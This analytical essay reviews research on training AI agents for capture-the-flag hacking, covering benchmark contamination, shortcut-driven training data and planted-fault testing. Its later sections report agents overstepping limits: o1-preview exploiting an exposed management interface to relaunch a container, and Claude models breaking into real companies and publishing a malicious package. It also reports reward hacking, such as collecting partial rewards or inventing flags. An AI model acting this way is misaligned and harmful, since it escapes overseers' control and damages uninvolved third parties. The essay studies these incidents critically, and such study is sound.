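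The test sets were 91 tasks from InterCode-CTF, 192 from NYU CTF Bench and all 40 from Cybench. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 22.0% of these 323 challenges before training and 31.9% after. That is 32 more challenges, with 16 high-school tasks from InterCode-CTF, 11 tasks from NYU CTF Bench and 5 from Cybench. The trained model slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3%, although it had learned partly from DeepSeek-V3's runs.

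The team removed three training challenges that also appeared in the test sets, but they probably missed others. Eleven CSAW challenges in the CTF-Dojo training list share names with challenges in the full *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) list, which also comes from CSAW. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 both solved six of them (almost_xor, baby_crypt, bananascript, grumpcheck, serial and Forgery), so the training data probably includes runs on those six. Matching names don't prove that the files match, but two different CSAW challenges would rarely share a name.

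This overlap could explain at most six of the 32 additional solves, but those six would be more than half of the 11 on NYU CTF Bench.

### Practice on simulated runs

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used simulated runs instead of working challenges. They collected 6,188 writeups from CTFtime, covering 4,610 challenges, and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to turn each writeup into a simulated run. One copy played the competitor and wrote commands based on the challenge description and a list of files, without seeing the writeup. The other copy played the computer. It had the writeup and the flag, and it made up plausible output for each command, since none of the commands were actually run.

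When the competitor got stuck, the simulated computer could add a short hint. Without hints, the competitor rarely reached the flag. The team kept runs that ended with the correct flag, had the right format and were judged by a language model to agree with the writeup. After they discarded overlong runs, 9,464 remained.

The table shows the share of the 323 test challenges that each model solved.

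| Model | Before training | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The scores in the middle column may be a little too high. The CTF-Dojo paper describes three runs per challenge, and averaging them would often give a fractional number of solved challenges, but all nine benchmark scores behind that column correspond to whole numbers. The team may have used only one run, or counted a challenge as solved if any of the three runs succeeded. In the second case, part of the gain would come from extra attempts, because the scores before training match those in *Cyber-Zero*, which used one run per challenge. In a separate test by Zhuo and colleagues, a second attempt made a modest difference, raising the trained 14B model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 7.7%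 to 9.6%.

### Methods or familiar solutions

Every simulated run follows a published solution, so the training might only have made more solutions familiar to the model. Zhuo and colleagues guarded against the most direct form of this by excluding all writeups from the competitions behind the test sets. This is stricter than removing individual challenges, but it doesn't remove techniques, which competitions often reuse. The NYU list alone has three challenges (baby_crypt, byte_me and modus operandi) with the same weakness. In each, a server uses ECB mode to encrypt whatever the attacker sends, so identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of output. A model could learn the standard attack from another competition's writeup and use it on all three.

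If the models benefited mainly from learning familiar solutions, practice on many more challenges should have helped much more. The simulated runs draw on up to 17 times as many challenges as the real ones, but the 32B model solved only five more test challenges after training on simulated runs than after training on real ones. This comparison is imperfect because the real runs contain genuine output and probably overlap with the test set. The smaller models also gained three to four points more from the simulated runs.

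Zhuo and colleagues also varied the number of simulated runs per writeup. The 14B model solved 5.7% of NYU CTF Bench after training on one run per writeup and 9.9% after training on three. The extra runs covered no new challenges, but they contained more wrong turns and recoveries and increased the total amount of training. The variety of challenges also mattered, since the 14B model solved 73.6% of InterCode-CTF after training on all of them and 58.2% after training on only a tenth, which was slightly less than before training. The model therefore seems to have learned both a way of working and a larger stock of techniques, but these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

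### Challenges written by a program

Both experiments rely on old competitions. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) instead introduces Random-Crypto, a program that generates as many challenges as the trainer wants. It picks one of 50 types, such as a Caesar cipher or RSA with small primes, then chooses a random key and encrypts a random flag. A language model adds a short story. The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

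No model can have memorized these flags. But the test challenges apparently cover the same 50 types as the training challenges, so the agent faces familiar kinds of problem with a new key. The test is therefore closer to an experiment with variants of known challenges than to a new competition.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. At each step, it made eight attempts at each of four challenges, and the training reinforced whichever attempts scored better than the others on the same challenge. Before penalties, the score was

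1.0 for the correct flag + 0.5 for code that runs without error + 0.2 for a valid tool call + 0.1 for the right answer format

An attempt could therefore earn a reward of 0.8 without finding the flag. On hard challenges, the model almost never found the flag, so it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. The researchers responded by training only on easy challenges. They also deducted points when the model invented a tool's output or made up a flag before doing any work.

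After training, the model solved about 88% to 90% of the easy test challenges at least once in eight attempts. The paper's text puts the score before training at 35%, but its tables imply 10%. The 10% matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, including the hard ones, so 35% is probably the right figure for comparison. The trained model was still unreliable, and its most consistent version solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of its eight attempts.

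Muzsai and colleagues then tested for transfer on 120 picoCTF challenges from six categories, including web security and forensics. Training with hints raised the share of challenges solved at least once by 11 percentage points, whether the hints continued throughout or stopped partway. Training without hints raised it by one point. The paper doesn't break these scores down by category, so the whole gain could have come from cryptography challenges.

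The second transfer test used 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The version that withdrew its hints improved from 4% to 19%, again counting any success in eight attempts, and the other two hardly changed. Muzsai and colleagues see this as a sign of transferable problem-solving, but the scores are too low for that. If a question has eight options and one right answer, random guessing succeeds at least once in eight attempts with probability

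1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

A model that scores 19% must usually be failing to give a usable answer, so the improvement probably has more to do with finishing in the right format than with cryptography.

A stricter test of transfer would leave a whole category of challenges out of training. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on everything except cryptography, train a second copy on an equal number of runs that include it, and test both on cryptography. If the first copy improved nearly as much as the second, it would have learned something general from training. No improvement in the first copy would support the strong form of the generalization explanation. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both have training challenges in all six of the categories they test, so their results can't show whether training transfers to an unseen category.

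### From fixing bugs to exploiting them

Software engineering skills might transfer to hacking, because repairing a flaw and exploiting one both require reading unfamiliar code. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the project's code from just before the repair. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

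Three models that other teams had trained to fix software bugs solved 0.1%, 1.7% and 2.0% of these tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models generalize poorly to security work. The bug-fixing training didn't make the models good at these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show whether it helped a little or did harm, because all three have 32 billion parameters and the study includes no general model of that size. Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times larger, solved only 1.9%.

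*Cyber-Zero* has a better comparison. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to fix bugs, solved 12.7% of the 323 CTF challenges, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B solved 23.2%. The bug-fixing training seems to have hurt its performance. A smaller bug-fixing model solved none, and Zhuo and colleagues read its runs and found that it failed to follow basic instructions.

Much of this harm was easy to reverse. After training on the simulated hacking runs, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 26.3%, close to the 27.9% of Qwen2.5-32B with the same training. This suggests that the bug-fixing model had mostly picked up habits that didn't suit the new scaffold, and hadn't lost the underlying ability. Some of the gain from training on hacking runs may therefore come from practice with the scaffold. Training a model on runs that use the same scaffold for tasks unrelated to security could measure that part.

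These results come from narrow training of fairly small models, so they don't imply that programming skill is useless for hacking. General coding agents such as Codex have done well on several of the benchmarks described earlier. On CyberGym, with GPT-4.1 as the model, the coding scaffold OpenHands solved 9.4% of tasks, while EnIGMA, which was built for hacking, solved 7.2%.

The low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the particular vulnerabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the vulnerabilities disclosed before its training cutoff and 12.5% of those disclosed after it. GPT-4.1 dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but there were only 142 newer vulnerabilities, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

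CyberGym's published scores are also out of date. The highest is 22.0%, which GPT-5 reached with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 tasks, and every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier. Current scores appear in the system cards that developers of newer models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, publish with each release.

### Learning from the wrong successes

CTF-Dojo kept any run that captured the flag as training data, regardless of how it did so. In the CTF-Abacus study, the agent demonstrated no exploit or derivation for 16% of the flags it recovered, mostly because it could read them directly. If the same share applied to CTF-Dojo's 486 training runs, nearly 80 of them would train a model to look for carelessly placed flags. The share could be higher, since a language model wrote the set-ups and the team tested only a tenth of them by hand. This habit might raise a model's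 score on a benchmark with similar faults, so a better score wouldn't reveal the problem.

Writeups create a less obvious shortcut. The CTF-Dojo team had at least one writeup for 150 of the challenges, and added these to the prompts as hints after deleting the flags. Hints raised Qwen3-Coder's solve rate across all 658 challenges from 23.9% to 32.5%. The team removed the hints before training and checked a fifth of the runs for traces of them. But a run can still contain the right move without the evidence an unaided solver would have needed to find it, and a model that imitates such runs may learn to guess. The simulated runs have a similar weakness, because the copy that invented the output already had the flag and could reveal it after a command that would have failed on a real machine.

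As a precaution against shortcuts, the CTF-Dojo team changed port numbers and file locations between attempts and added irrelevant code. In four attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these changes and 169 without them. The more convincing of the paper's two explanations is that each change rebuilt the environment, so one that had been set up incorrectly could be set up correctly the next time. The paper also presents the increase as evidence that variety prevents overfitting, but Qwen3-Coder wasn't being trained between attempts, so it had no opportunity to overfit.

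To test the objection, an experimenter could train one model only on runs with a demonstrated exploit and another on an equal number of unfiltered runs, then compare them on challenges known to have no exposed flags.

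## Agents that improvised when the test environment was faulty

The experiments described so far used challenges that worked as intended or that researchers had altered on purpose. When a challenge breaks by accident, the agent faces a situation that nobody designed and no writeup covers. In a few such runs, agents found a way around the problem, and these are counterexamples to the view that agents only repeat known solutions.

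### A challenge that did not start

The best-known case appears in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024), a safety report on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The challenge required o1-preview to attack a program running in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine. A bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure stopped the container from starting, so there was nothing to attack.

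When the agent couldn't connect, it treated the failure as a possible network fault and looked for other machines. It found a management interface for the computer that ran the challenges, which OpenAI had left open by mistake. Through this interface, the agent located the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it wouldn't start. When that failed, the agent launched a new copy of the container, with settings changed so that it would reveal the flag.

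OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model reaches its goal by an easier route than the designers intended. It considers the behaviour benign and part of the troubleshooting it expects from models. A program that only compares flags scores such a run the same as an ordinary solve, as it also did when an agent read a flag from the benchmark's own software package.

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a second card, covering the full o1 model, and reported no reward hacking of this kind on the hacking tasks. This doesn't mean o1 was less resourceful, because OpenAI may have fixed the container by then, leaving o1 nothing to work around. OpenAI had also changed its testing method, and o1-preview's reported solve rate on university-level challenges rose from 0% to 25% between the two cards.

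A footnote in the September card is less dramatic evidence than the broken container but may be more useful. It reports that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the competition organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, which was working normally, the organisers expected solvers to use an advanced Python technique, but a simple one worked. The public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so a model reciting a guide would have used it.

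### Anthropic's search through its own logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. The OpenAI models used a previously unknown vulnerability, which no writeup could have described, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

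Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made that untrue. The six runs belong to three incidents:

- In four runs of one challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target.
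- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.
- In one run, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

According to Anthropic, Claude used basic techniques, exploiting weak passwords and services that didn't require a login, and didn't find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), was worried about the agents' speed and scale but said, "They're not doing anything humans haven't done before."

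The agents' persistence was more unusual than their techniques. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and spent most of them trying to set up the account it needed to publish its package, abandoning several failed approaches along the way. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then turned to the real company and quickly broke in. The real system was apparently much easier to break into than the challenge, so this quick success is not evidence of greater hacking skill.

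In September 2026, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents and seven runs, because its first search had missed some logs. In the additional run, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The agent recognised that the task was impossible and tried to quit, but the scaffold's quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and in between it looked for other routes and broke into a third party's machine. If the quit command had worked, the run would probably have ended with a failed task and no break-in.

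Whether an agent improvises can therefore depend on whether the scaffold lets it give up, but forcing agents to continue may not help in most cases. When Benkraouda and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Codex to persist and removed its option to quit, it solved only 10% of the challenges it had previously abandoned.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents in the September assessment. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it reached was part of the exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that the models were reckless. Mythos 5 was resourceful in pursuing the flag but misjudged its situation. When Anthropic showed it the outputs from its run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly said so about only 1%.

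### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar situation

These cases count against the strong form of the generalization explanation. In the o1-preview challenge, the target program wasn't running, so a writeup of the challenge would have described an attack that couldn't work. The agent had to realise this, find out what else it could reach and see how that might lead to the flag. An agent that could only replay a known solution would have stalled when the connection failed.

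These cases are also evidence that agents don't always stall when the scaffold lacks a ready-made tool. OpenAI gave o1-preview the standard tools in Kali Linux and nothing made for this fault, and the agent managed with those. But this is compatible with the main premise of the tooling explanation, that models have more skill than their scores suggest.

One could object that the agents only recombined well-documented skills. Manuals and tutorials explain how to diagnose a failed connection, look for other services on a network and restart a broken container. The model had probably seen each step many times in training, and perhaps much of the sequence too. The techniques in Anthropic's incidents are just as well documented.

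This reply weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it, because fitting familiar steps to an unfamiliar situation takes more than remembering a solution, and human hackers do it all the time. Still, it is a modest kind of generalization, and an agent could be good at it but fail at a kind of attack it had never seen, such as the poorly documented cryptanalysis that players at the hardest competitions say models struggle with.

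The fault also made the task easier for o1-preview. Anyone with control of the management interface could read the flag without finding the vulnerability in the program. The run is good evidence of troubleshooting skill, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent could have solved the challenge as designed.

### Possible or reliable

We know about these runs because they were striking. OpenAI chose its example because it was noteworthy, and Anthropic was searching for break-ins. Neither account would include an agent that found the server down and retried the connection until its budget ran out.

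Rare events become likely when there are enough runs. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges and allowed 12 attempts at each, which makes at least 1,200 attempts per model. If every attempt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a striking workaround, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

A single success shows that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. For o1-preview, we don't even know how many of the 12 attempts at the challenge involved the fault. If the container failed to start in all 12, the agent may have found a way around the fault only once in 12 tries. If the container failed to start only once, the agent succeeded in its only try.

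Although o1-preview improvised well on this occasion, the rest of the September card suggests that it was a brittle and unreliable hacker. The version that improvised performed about as well as the final model, which solved 7.3% of professional-level challenges and no university-level ones, even with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes failed to change strategy when their first idea didn't work.

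Anthropic's later experiments show how misleading one run can be. In July, the company was cautiously encouraged that its research model had stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again in only about 5% of the continuations. The experiment tested whether the model would hold back, not whether it could improvise, but a workaround seen in a single run could be just as unrepresentative. Results already varied widely between runs on ordinary challenges, where nothing was broken.

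### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate

In its search of 141,006 runs, Anthropic counted six in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. That rate, about one in 23,500, does not measure how often agents improvise, because Anthropic had no reason to count workarounds that stayed within the exercise, even if they were more ingenious than the break-ins.

The success rate should also be calculated from the runs that contained an obstacle the agent could get around, not from all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In many of those, the agent may have had no need to improvise. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs contained such an obstacle. Six successes would be a rate of 30% if there were 20 of these runs, and 0.03% if there were 20,000.

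The six runs aren't independent either, since four involve the same model, challenge and real company. With different challenges, the count could easily have been two or twenty.

In September, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million logs, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is about 2,900 times lower than the July rate. Nearly all of the difference comes from which logs Anthropic searched, and none from a change in what the agents could do.

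### Planting faults on purpose

In a fair test, the experimenter would deliberately make a faulty version of each challenge, and people would check that a competent human could still reach the flag in it without breaking the rules. The experimenter would then randomly assign each run the working or the faulty version, in an environment sealed off from real systems. They would count every outcome, including runs where the agent repeated the same command, gave up, reported the fault or made up a flag.

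The main result would be the share of its performance that the agent keeps:

share kept = solve rate with the fault / solve rate without it

An agent whose score falls from 60% to 24% keeps 40% of its performance. The fault is assigned to runs at random, so the drop can't come from picking harder challenges for the faulty group.

An experimenter could compare the two explanations by testing the agent on some faults that troubleshooting guides describe and others invented for the test. In half of the runs with each kind, the agent would have a tool that helps diagnose or repair the fault. If the tool restored the solve rate on both kinds, missing tools would be the better explanation. Weak generalization would be the better explanation if the agent coped with the documented faults but failed on equally difficult invented ones even with the tool.

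In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran a similar experiment on general-purpose agents, testing six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In the faulty runs, the software introduced one fault partway through: a tool call timed out, a tool disappeared, a tool rejected the name of one of its inputs, or a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. Another language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

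| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time (first row). Compared with this baseline, which accounts for chance variation between runs, only the missing tool clearly made a difference.

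That result supports the weak form of the tooling explanation. The agents often couldn't replace a lost tool, but they still kept 63% of their usual performance (39.9 / 63.3). Poor improvisation may not explain the whole drop. Kraishan describes recovery as possible in every task but also says that no retry can undo the loss of a tool, so some tasks may have had no substitute.

Reasoning versions of the models changed their next action after a fault more often than ordinary versions did, by 10.4 percentage points, but recovered at about the same rate. They also noticed problems less often, by 9.3 points. Each run allowed only 15 tool calls, so the study can't show whether an agent would eventually find a way around a fault after hundreds of actions, as Anthropic's agents did.

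Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, test repairs with software that records an agent's run, replays it with a planted fault, and then replays it again with a change to the scaffold. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever change they made. A scaffold can retry a failed call without understanding the task, but detecting that a normal-looking answer is wrong is much harder.

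Even random faults need careful design. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that common agent benchmarks don't control the type of fault, how long it lasts or whether another route exists. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent received information that could have revealed the fault. An agent that couldn't have discovered the fault shouldn't count as brittle for missing it.

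For hacking, Anthropic's simulations of its own incidents come fairly close to a planted-fault test. In one set, the company gave Claude models misconfigured CTF tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted every run, so these are real rates, unlike the figure of six in 141,006. They are probably too high to apply elsewhere, because another model controlled the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

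These rates also measure the models' willingness more than their ability. In another simulation, Anthropic kept the necessary attacks simple so that the results would depend less on ability. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the prohibited attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Some agents may therefore be able to get around a fault but decline to. A test of hacking skill has to provide a permitted way around each fault, or agents that follow the rules will be scored as brittle.
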